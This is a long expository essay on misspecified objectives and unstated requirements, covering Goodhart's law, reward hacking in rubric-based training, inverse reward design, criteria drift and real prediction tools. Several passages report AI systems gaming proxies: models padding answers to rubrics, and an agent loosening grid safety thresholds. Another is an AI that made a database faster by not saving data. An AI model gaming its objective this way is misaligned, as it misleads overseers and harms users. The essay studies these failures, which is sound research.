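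In the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses, most of the reward is for including something, and much less is for avoiding faults. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. These are correlations, and the two-point fall left the share far above the floor that Theorem 1 predicts. Including a requirement in the objective does not fully protect it either. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) reports that as the total rubric score rises, models do worse on some of the qualities that the rubric itself covers.

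The early improvement isn't guaranteed either. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's true accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50 per cent at training step 15 to 44 per cent at step 30 and 33 per cent at step 45, while its proxy reward rose. Simulated agents in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sometimes lost true reward suddenly as they became more capable, so a team may not get a gradual warning.

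### When an omission does little harm

Every attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model competes for the same resource, but many real requirements don't. If the triage nurse wants alerts in larger type, providing it doesn't reduce accuracy, so optimisation creates no pressure to make the type either smaller or larger.

An omitted requirement can also improve along with the proxy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give the example of reasoning effort that makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so rewarding accuracy improves coherence too. They argue that this reduces the neglect of unmeasured qualities but doesn't end it unless the measured and unmeasured qualities are perfectly linked.

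Whether a proxy still tracks the true goal under strong optimisation depends partly on how large the proxy's errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies this discrepancy between a measure and the true goal. If very large discrepancies are extremely rare, as in a normal distribution, the highest-scoring of many candidates is probably a good one. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail, so that huge errors occasionally occur, the top candidate is increasingly likely to have won because of such an error. More optimisation can then be useless or harmful.

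Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to discrepancies that depend on the goal. Let the score M be the goal G plus a discrepancy, both normally distributed with mean zero. Call their variances a and b, with a larger than b, and call their covariance c. Among candidates that score above a high threshold m, the average goal is approximately

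E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, about 80 per cent of each extra point of score is real improvement. In another example, the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the goal is low. The average goal then falls towards zero, its minimum, as the threshold rises. A developer usually can't observe either the goal or the discrepancy, so can't easily tell which case applies.

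### How far a trained predictor resembles the robot

The triage model is not much like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot. The model doesn't move beds or nurses around, and its training stops once it has been fitted to a fixed set of past records. The zero-one loss gives a missed intensive care patient the same weight as a false alarm, but it still counts every miss as an error, so training doesn't push the number of misses to its maximum.

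The resemblance is stronger when a resource is scarce. If the hospital caps flags at one patient in five, a flag used to raise the score can't go to a patient who doesn't affect it. The resemblance also grows if the hospital keeps redesigning the model to improve the same score. It is stronger still for recommendation systems and language models trained by reinforcement learning, because their outputs can change in many ways to raise the score.

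An optimiser may not completely ignore the qualities its objective omits. In Wang and Huang's model, a number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the measured reward drives the agent's behaviour, and the person's actual goals drive the rest. A measured quality gets a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is its weight in the reward and w is its weight for the person. An unmeasured quality has no weight in the reward, so it gets only (1 − λ)w.

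In the platform example, with r and w both equal to 1, a λ of 0.5 gives weights of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The optimum is then about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a utility of 19.0, which is below the best possible 20 but above the starting level of 16. At λ = 0.9, utility is 15.5, below the starting level. Wang and Huang prove that some distortion is inevitable whenever evaluation misses part of what matters, but they measure it against the best possible result, so their proof does not imply that utility falls below its starting level.

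### Protecting what the objective leaves out

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is to let the objective refer to the full state of the world, so that the robot must hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility, because nothing else has changed.

A robot that leaves the omitted attributes unchanged is safe, but it can achieve very little. At (1, 1, 7, 7) the platform has no spare resource, so if diversity and well-being must stay at 7, the robot can't improve on the starting point. Such a robot is also hard to build, because it has to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed for it.

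The other remedy is for the person to review the state at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. This fails in the worst case, because a robot could destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which cuts an unmentioned attribute only as far as it needs to. Small gains in the proxy are then real gains if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews. On the platform, the designers could safely optimise revenue and engagement up to (5, 5, 5, 5) and then switch the optimiser off.

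With both remedies, the person can reach the best possible state by always choosing the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities. From (1, 1, 7, 7), they might first let the robot trade diversity for revenue while it holds the other two constant. This leads to (5, 1, 5, 7), with a utility of 18. Trading well-being for engagement then leads to (5, 5, 5, 5).

These results assume that the person always knows how much they care about each attribute. The proxy is incomplete because the person can't convey everything to the robot, and the model doesn't cover requirements they haven't yet recognised. At each review they would also have to judge community well-being, the hardest of the four attributes to measure.

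Experiments with language models support revising the objective regularly, though the benefits are limited. In *RARE* (2026), training runs were split at three checkpoints into a branch that kept the old rubric and a branch that used a revised one, and the revised rubric led to better video scripts each time. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update to a simple reward model brought it back into line with an expert's scores, but over-optimisation returned within 200 training steps. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less.

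### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem between people. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would set out the worker's reward for every action in every situation, and people can almost never write one. They fail to think of some situations and decide that others aren't worth the cost of drafting terms for. Some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to verify. People may also leave a term open because they expect to know more later.

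Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see close parallels in AI. Designers overlook some situations, limit engineering effort, and want things that no known method can teach a machine. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", so designers should plan for incomplete objectives instead of treating each one as a mistake.

They conclude that rewarding the measurable part of a job more strongly can worsen performance on the job as a whole. A school that pays teachers based on test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so it might do better to pay a fixed salary. By the same reasoning, the designers of a self-driving car may need to weaken the reward for speed if they can't reliably measure cooperation with other drivers.

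People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box they carry across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because they know other people would blame them for breaking it. A robot with the same reward ignores the vase. A rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough, because nobody would mind about the vase if the boxes contained urgent medical supplies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need to predict what a community would consider wrong in each situation.

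Language models have learned a good deal about such expectations but may not act on them. In Zhang and Coston's tests, many responses mentioned the problem with the target variable but left it in the code.

### The stated objective as evidence

Another way to fill the gaps is to infer what the designer meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its stated reward as evidence about the intended one. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps of dirt and grass, without considering lava.

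The method assumes that Alice probably chose a reward that works well by her real standards in the places where she tested it. For each possible true reward, the probability that she would write a particular proxy is proportional to

exp(β × V)

Here V is the average true reward that a robot following the proxy would earn in the test environment, and β describes how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward from the proxy.

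Suppose the robot considers two possibilities, that Alice doesn't mind lava and that she always wants to avoid it. Her maps contained no lava, so both possibilities fit the proxy equally well and the robot remains unsure. It then plans cautiously, judging each route by the lowest reward it would get under either possibility, and goes around the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world with about 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. The method also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Results were much worse when the proxy relied on a classifier that sorted all terrain into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target. The designer was simulated too, so the tests don't show how well the assumption fits the mistakes real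 people make.

Another drawback of the method is that a cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even something good like a pot of gold. The robot also can't infer the true reward unless the rewards it considers from the start include something close to it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states that the designer "knows implicitly" what the true reward is.

Inverse reward design would help with some gaps in the triage model more than others. If every training record included a blood oxygen reading, the method could make the system appropriately uncertain about patients without one. But the records do include patients who needed intensive care, and the developers still chose a loss that penalises a missed patient and a false alarm equally. The method would treat that choice as evidence that the developers were fairly content with the results, and so could infer the nurse's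 requirement incorrectly.

### How much information a safe objective would need

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a fixed objective must convey about people's preferences for an extremely capable agent to pursue it safely. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which creates a risk of a catastrophic blackout.

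They define a result as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V between two baselines. The first baseline is the best average result from acting with no information about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for instance, would probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second, which they expect to be much worse, is the best average result when a fully capable agent optimises a reward that contains no such information.

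Their first theorem gives the minimum information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent's average result to reach V:

information ≥ (1/p) × D

D = V × log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))

The value q is the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of its results. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about deliberately, and p is the highest of these chances. If p is tiny, the designer can't know in advance which good outcomes will be achievable, so the objective has to identify a very large number of alternatives correctly.

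The bound depends heavily on these values. With V = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p = one in a million, it is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which doesn't look prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues give far larger figures, as illustrations rather than measurements. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

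The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a similar one. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into clusters, with rewards that are identical within a cluster but independent between clusters. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement could remain enormous, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. Because people and trained models generalise constantly, this omission is probably the most important gap between the theorem and real systems.

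Their third theorem is more encouraging. It applies to an agent that is penalised for moving too far from the harmless, uninformed behaviour of the first baseline. If the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out, some proxy and some level of optimisation produce a better result than that baseline, however few bits the designer can convey. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right level, but it fits the platform example, where stopping at a proxy value of 10 gave the best result and continuing to 14.14 left the platform worse off than at the start.

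None of this settles what happens when developers train a model for a limited time and then deploy it without further changes. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising its training objective when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when it would be safe.

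## Why users recognise some requirements only when they see outputs

People often raise a requirement for the first time when an output breaks it. Inverse reward design and regular reviews of a proxy instead assume that people know what they care about, even if they can't convey all of it to a machine. Suppose the triage nurse tries the finished model and sees it put a man with advanced cancer at the bottom of the list. He is in severe pain, but his notes say he has refused intensive care, so the model correctly predicts that he won't go there. The nurse objects at once, but never mentioned such patients when the developers asked what the model should do.

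The nurse may have had this requirement all along without putting it into words, or may have formed it on seeing the list. If the nurse already had it, the developers might have discovered it by asking better questions, and it will probably stay the same once the model meets it. If the list prompted it, a different list might have prompted a different requirement, and the next version of the model may prompt another.

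### Tacit and constructed requirements

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how.

Users leave other requirements unstated because they seem too obvious to mention. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI system that tried to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The system made the store about six times faster by not saving the values. The benchmark's values were predictable, so they could be regenerated when needed. Krentsel and colleagues admit they hadn't thought to say that the store must save what its users give it.

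Psychologists have found reasons to doubt that people always have a preference before someone asks about it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that many people who chose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win still put a higher price on the second bet, which makes it hard to say which they really prefer. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when they need one, and that how they are asked affects the result. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that a system that learns from people's preferences also helps to form them, so people's satisfaction can't show whether the system gave them what they wanted or changed what they wanted.

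Software engineers have long used the name IKIWISI, short for "I'll know it when I see it", for requirements that users recognise only when they see a result. Boehm (2000), in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, contrasts this pattern with the "good old days" when teams settled requirements before they began the design. *Requirements change*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, adds that large systems often address problems that nobody can define completely, and that stakeholders' understanding of the problem keeps changing during development.

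Past behaviour would help to tell the two explanations apart. If records from before the model arrived show nurses moving dying patients in pain up the queue, the nurses already held the requirement. To look for evidence that they construct it, the hospital could split its nurses at random, show one half many lists with such patients at the bottom and the other half very few, and then ask everyone to judge the same new lists. If the two halves gave different verdicts, the earlier lists must have affected their standards. Agreement would prove less, because both halves could have constructed the same requirement. The nurses should judge lists instead of writing down rules, since seeing a list might only remind someone of a rule they already follow.

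Some evidence supports each explanation. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, found that people conveyed their preferences better by making choices than by writing instructions for an AI agent. Two choices were enough to predict a person's preferences as well as their written prompt did. Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of turning preferences into prompts, which suggests that people had preferences but struggled to express them. People also misjudged which method worked better and often picked the less accurate one.

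*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing only the wording of the question could shift the preferences people expressed, though the effect varied between settings. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour.) A different answer doesn't always mean the person's preference has changed, because a new question can draw attention to something they already cared about.

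### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build software with language models decide what counted as a good output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or other named entities from a tweet and describe each in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. Participants had 100 tweets and up to 40 minutes. They used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and collects thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades on individual outputs. It then generates several automatic checks for each criterion and keeps the one that best matches the person's grades.

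The participants' standards changed in two ways, and Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by marking down any output in which the extracted entities were not all proper nouns. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

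In the proper-noun change, both participants applied a clear rule and then relaxed it to suit the model's behaviour, so they don't seem to have discovered a tacit requirement. Some of the added criteria may have been tacit, though. One participant graded outputs before choosing any criteria, found rules that weren't in the prompt, and doubted that they could have worked out all of those rules from the prompt alone.

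Another case could fit either explanation. Two participants wanted no hashtags in the output, and EvalGen produced the same check for both, which looked for the # character. One of them was happy for the model to extract Nike from "#Nike". The other didn't want Nike extracted at all, but could only make that clear after grading several outputs.

Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. A person may therefore judge early and late outputs by different standards, and a check that EvalGen selects to match all the grades may match neither standard. Several participants wanted to change their earlier grades. One twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades, so the recorded grades may hide some of the change in standards. When asked whether the finished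 checks agreed with their grades, participants gave scores from 1 to 6 out of 7. The main reason for low confidence was that they were still unsure of their criteria.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before they judge outputs, but a study of nine people working for 40 minutes can't support a claim that strong. Shankar and colleagues also doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants had adapted them to the outputs they saw. They compare the participants to courts, whose standards never fully settle because new cases keep arriving. A longer study with a fixed model could test whether the criteria eventually settle.

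In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied 15 practitioners at IBM who wrote criteria for an AI judge and revised them until they were satisfied. When participants scored outputs one at a time, the most common change, at 37 per cent, was to make a definition more specific. One task was to judge how inclusive an email about an office Christmas party was. Participants disagreed about whether it should name every culture's holiday or none. One wanted a $40 limit on presents, a criterion that few people would think of before reading a draft that mentioned a gift exchange. Some participants also added instructions, such as reviewing each summary separately, apparently to make the judge apply a standard they already had rather than to change it.

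### Criteria that fit the sample too closely

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) raises the objection that criteria drift may partly be overfitting. A machine learning model overfits when it learns quirks of its training examples that don't carry over to new cases. Similarly, a person who has seen three outputs may write criteria that describe only those three.

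Szymanski and colleagues recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay users who had received dietary advice or help with learning. Each participant worked through three scenarios in their field, such as dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease or feedback on a student's algebra mistake. They first read the prompt and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. Then they read three answers, each from a different language model, and spent about fifteen minutes revising and adding criteria. Five language models also wrote criteria before and after seeing the answers.

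People produced about as many new or revised criteria after seeing the answers as they had written before. Some of these criteria corrected mistakes. One dietitian added a criterion ruling out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them. The dietitian also had a criterion against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so the answer may only have led them to state more of a general view about restrictive diets.

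Other added criteria were more closely tied to the answers. The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable wording or visual layout before seeing any answers, but afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each about wording and 1.4 about layout. Their criteria about asking the client follow-up questions fell from an average of 2.6 each to 0.6. The criteria of experts, lay users and language models also became more alike.

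The language models mostly described what was already in the answers. One model added a criterion that credited an answer for setting out the next steps in solving an equation, but a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step.

People's criteria could converge because they overfit to the answers they saw, or because those answers reminded everyone of the same neglected point. A dietitian, for example, may always have wanted readable advice but thought it too obvious to mention. Szymanski and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. Their study can't separate the two because everyone in a field saw the same three answers to each scenario, and no group spent the extra fifteen minutes thinking without seeing any answers.

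They recommend collecting experts' criteria before showing them any outputs, though they haven't tested this advice. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants recommended the opposite, that everyone should look at 20 or more examples first. A team could do both by keeping separate lists of the criteria people wrote before and after seeing outputs. It could then check whether the later criteria still separate good outputs from bad ones in a fresh set.

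### Inconsistent grading and rising standards

People may also change a verdict because they are inconsistent. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both rounds, which the researchers didn't know in advance. Their two ratings of it agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance. A single researcher's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be convincing evidence that their view had really changed.

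The importance researchers attached to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable. This suggests that their ratings varied more than their priorities did, so "drift" may overstate the result. Zhang and colleagues also tuned a system for choosing ideas to match the first round of ratings. The new ideas seemed better until the team adjusted for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. But this adjustment is noisy, which makes a real improvement harder to detect.

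Graders can also misunderstand criteria. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating chatbots confused correctness with depth, and relevance with consistency. Some confusion remained in a second round, which presented the criteria only as questions. So when a grader reinterprets a criterion, their standards may have changed, or they may just be misunderstanding it in a different way.

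A much larger sample can reveal a shift despite this inconsistency. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Voters can choose a winner, call a tie or say that both answers are bad. The analysis included only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024.

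The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent over the period and, for the same pair of models, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years. Returning voters became harsher, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. But the stronger model's share of votes that named a winner showed no trend in 2024. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make the next verdict harsher, so the change probably built up slowly, unlike the drift within a single session that Shankar and colleagues saw.

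Chen and colleagues assume that a voter rejects both answers when

max(q₁, q₂) < r

Here q₁ and q₂ are the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. If the models don't change, rejections can increase because r rises or because voters notice more flaws by looking more closely, which lowers q₁ and q₂. Harder questions could have the same effect, but the increase remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. A higher r is a new standard, whereas voters who look more closely may have learned to apply an old standard more carefully. The votes don't distinguish between these explanations, so even this evidence doesn't settle whether the voters' requirements were tacit or constructed.

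### A classifier for citizens' proposals in Brazil

*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) traces the requirements of one project from January 2025 to March 2026. Brazil's national platform for public participation holds over 60,000 proposals that citizens have written in their own words. A team was building a classifier to sort them by theme, so that officials could organise and answer them and the platform could recommend proposals to citizens.

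The project had no overall specification, so Ferreira and colleagues reconstructed one from 43 artifacts, including issues, code changes, notebooks, presentations and meeting notes. They then interviewed six people, including the former director of the government body that owned the platform. They defined a requirement as any condition the classifier had to meet for people to accept, integrate or use it, whether or not anyone had documented it. After merging different wordings of the same need, they had 95 requirements and criteria. Of these, 38 appeared explicitly in an issue or a meeting note.

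| Type | Reconstructed | Formalised |
|---|---|---|
| Functions the system must perform | 21 | 13 |
| Other requirements, such as quality and resource limits | 12 | 6 |
| Criteria for accepting an output or deliverable | 23 | 13 |
| Criteria for assessing the system | 22 | 6 |
| Criteria for the project's success | 17 | 0 |
| Total | 95 | 38 |

The success criteria describe what would make the project worthwhile, and none of the 17 was formalised. One interviewee had expected the classifier to be right most of the time, but the team never decided how often it had to be right.

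Ferreira and colleagues call the other 57 items tacit, meaning that they guided decisions without appearing in the project's records as requirements. This definition includes requirements that someone could easily have stated if asked, so the 40 per cent figure measures how much the team wrote down rather than how much people knew.

The team needed a dictionary of categories before it could label proposals and train the classifier. A draft passed between the government body, the developers and the platform's moderators. It seemed almost finished when someone responded, "that's not at all what I want, from a business point of view". This could have been a tacit requirement that the person recognised only on seeing the draft. But Ferreira and colleagues found that people disagreed about the purpose of the categories and who was entitled to decide on them, so several people may have already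 known what they wanted and wanted different things.

The team eventually adapted a vocabulary that the federal administration already used. The former director said the government body had suggested it as the best option available but didn't think it was good. The former director also criticised it for using the administration's language instead of the citizens'. The vocabulary still became the standard for judging the categories. It also helped persuade the team to stop grouping proposals automatically and instead train a classifier on labelled examples, a change that no requirements document recorded.

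In the other episode, an output that people liked became a requirement. For work on Brazil's Climate Plan, a prototype that used commercial AI services produced themes that the ministry agreed with. The team then expected its own models to do at least as well as this commercial product, even though the government body had wanted to avoid depending on ready-made ones. The new target may have been a constructed requirement, though the ministry could have had similar themes in mind already. Only one interviewee described this episode, and it didn't concern the classifier.

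A user's reaction can be hard to interpret even when researchers witness it. During an interview, the former director looked at a table of results and asked whether each proposal could have only one tag. The director said that people had discussed multiple tags before, so this was not a new requirement. Seeing the table, possibly with some influence from the interviewer, had brought up an old expectation.

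Other requirements appeared late for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgement of the outputs. The team had developed the model on graphics processors in a laboratory and assumed that production would have them too. The production servers had none, so the model had to run on ordinary processors.

The study has important limitations. Its first author was an engineer on the team who conducted all the interviews and did most of the analysis, although a second author reviewed the coding. Interviewees were recalling past events to a colleague and may have softened their criticism. The government side produced few of the artifacts, and no citizens or ministry managers took part. Other researchers might have merged or split the 95 items differently, which would change the 40 per cent figure. The study also covers only one project, so the figure may not apply elsewhere.

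### How many outputs someone needs to see

Recognising a requirement on sight is useful only if the person sees an output that breaks it. Let p be the share of outputs that break a requirement, and d the chance that a user notices when one does. If the user inspects n randomly chosen outputs, the chance of discovering the requirement is

1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

If a violation occurs in 1 per cent of outputs, a user who always notices it has an 18 per cent chance of finding it in 20 outputs, because 1 − 0.99²⁰ is about 0.18. To have a 95 per cent chance, the user needs to see 299 outputs, or 598 if they notice only half of the violations.

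| Share of outputs with the violation | Chance of finding it in 20 outputs | Outputs for a 95% chance if users notice all violations | Outputs for a 95% chance if users notice half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 18% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Looking at 20 examples would reveal most common problems but few rare ones. Two of Shankar and colleagues' participants graded outputs before choosing criteria, and they looked at between five and ten outputs. Someone who looks at ten outputs has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing a violation that occurs once in a hundred. Users probably also miss some violations in the outputs they read. Five of the nine participants distrusted their own grades because software could judge some criteria, such as whether an answer exceeded a word limit, better than they could.

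Finding every missing requirement requires inspecting more outputs than finding one. If there are ten unstated requirements, and each output has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking each of them, inspecting 299 outputs gives only about a 60 per cent chance of finding all ten. A 95 per cent chance requires 525. Users may also need several examples before they see a pattern. At the same 1 per cent rate, the chance of seeing at least three violations of a particular requirement in 299 outputs is about 58 per cent.

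These figures hold only if the sample represents the cases the model will handle in use. If the developers test the triage model only on daytime records, they won't find a fault that occurs only at night, however many outputs they inspect. Choosing difficult cases can reveal faults much faster than random sampling, but the developers first have to guess which cases will be difficult.

### Why nobody can certify that the requirements are complete

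Krentsel and colleagues argue that the hospital couldn't certify that it had closed the requirement gap just because the nurses had inspected thousands of outputs and run out of objections. It would have to show that, in every relevant situation, its written requirements allow exactly the behaviour that stakeholders would accept.

One approach would be to record the stakeholders' verdict on everything the system might do. Krentsel and colleagues give three reasons why this generally isn't feasible:

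- People can often judge a particular case more easily than they can state the general rule, so their written rules may not cover cases they haven't judged.
- People's intentions develop as they encounter new behaviour. For example, a company may realise that refunds need human approval only after its AI agent processes its first four-figure refund.
- Nobody can list every relevant situation. A complete list would be a perfect model of the environment, so the hospital would have to close the model gap as well.

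The other approach is to predict stakeholders' verdicts instead of collecting them all. Past verdicts aren't enough to fully specify a trained predictor, and a formal description of stakeholders' judgement would have to capture how they use tacit knowledge, deal with unfamiliar cases and change their minds. Krentsel and colleagues compare this to building a "human simulator" for the task, and nobody yet knows how to build one.

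The gap is harder to close whether the nurse's requirement was tacit or constructed. If every requirement were tacit and stable, a patient team in a small, unchanging setting might eventually collect them all. That is less plausible if people also construct requirements, because any new output might lead to another requirement.

The hospital's list could still be complete, but nobody could prove it. Inspection can, however, put an upper limit on how often people would object. If the nurses examine 299 randomly chosen outputs and object to none, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that they would object to fewer than 1 per cent of such outputs. This limit holds only while the mix of patients and the nurses' standards stay the same. In an emergency department that sees 50,000 patients a year, 1 per cent is 500 people.

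## Prediction tools whose mismatch appeared in use

Users and outside researchers sometimes discover a missing requirement only after a model has begun to affect decisions. This happened in the United States with an algorithm that selected patients for extra medical help, a risk score for reports of child neglect, and two hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each tool left out something that the organisation or its staff needed, but people discovered the omissions in different ways.

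### Health costs in place of health need

Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex health needs and use commercial algorithms to decide who should get it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a widely used one that affected millions of patients. The health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, which is a proxy-construct mismatch.

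The cost of treating patients depends on how much care they receive as well as on how ill they are. Black patients have less access to care than White patients, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill White patients. Sick people still generally cost more to treat, and cost looked like an effective proxy for illness by some measures of predictive accuracy.

Suppose each chronic condition calls for $2,000 of treatment a year, and one group of patients gets 80 per cent of the treatment it needs while another gets 50 per cent. A patient with five conditions then costs $8,000 in the better-served group and $5,000 in the other, where it takes eight conditions to reach $8,000. If the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, it will take patients with five conditions from the better-served group and turn away patients with seven from the other. Better prediction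 can't fix this, because a model that predicted every bill exactly would select the same patients.

The real algorithm had the same effect. At a given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. For this calculation, they kept the number of places fixed and replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off for automatic enrolment with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill in both groups.

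This calculation uses full information about how ill each patient was. A working model would have to predict illness, so retraining the model on a measure of health would probably reallocate fewer places. The calculation also assumes that places should go to the sickest patients, who may not be the ones the programme can help most.

A doctor using the algorithm would have struggled to notice the problem, because it appears only when someone compares many patients with the same score. Suppose that Black and White patients at one score differ by one chronic condition on average, and that the number of conditions has a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The doctor would first have to think of looking for the difference, and would then need records for about 63 patients from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with a standard statistical test. The researchers had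 scores, race and health records for thousands of patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, which reproduced them on its own national data. A revised target that combined health with cost then reduced the bias by 84 per cent. This was a test on existing records, so it doesn't show how patients would fare if health systems adopted the new version. One manufacturer's revision also wouldn't fix the wider problem, since Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm as typical of an industry-wide approach.

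### Immediate safety and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call screener gathers information about each report and recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that scores reports from 1 to 20 using county records such as those on earlier welfare cases, criminal justice and behavioural health. The county's Department of Human Services describes the model's target as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* that child welfare models commonly use proxies of this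 kind for the risk of future maltreatment.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The workers were aware of a mismatch between what the risk-scoring tool they used predicted and what they were trying to decide. *Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025), a paper on specifying predictive models, describes this as a difference in timescale, because the workers cared most about immediate risk to the child, while the score predicted longer-term risk from administrative records.

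A family's score may not match the danger in the current call. A family with years of county records might score highly even if today's call is about missed school, and a child in danger tonight might score low because the family has hardly any records. Workers told the researchers that the tool picked out people who were "tripping on every single crack that they seem to encounter" rather than families who were "slipping through the cracks".

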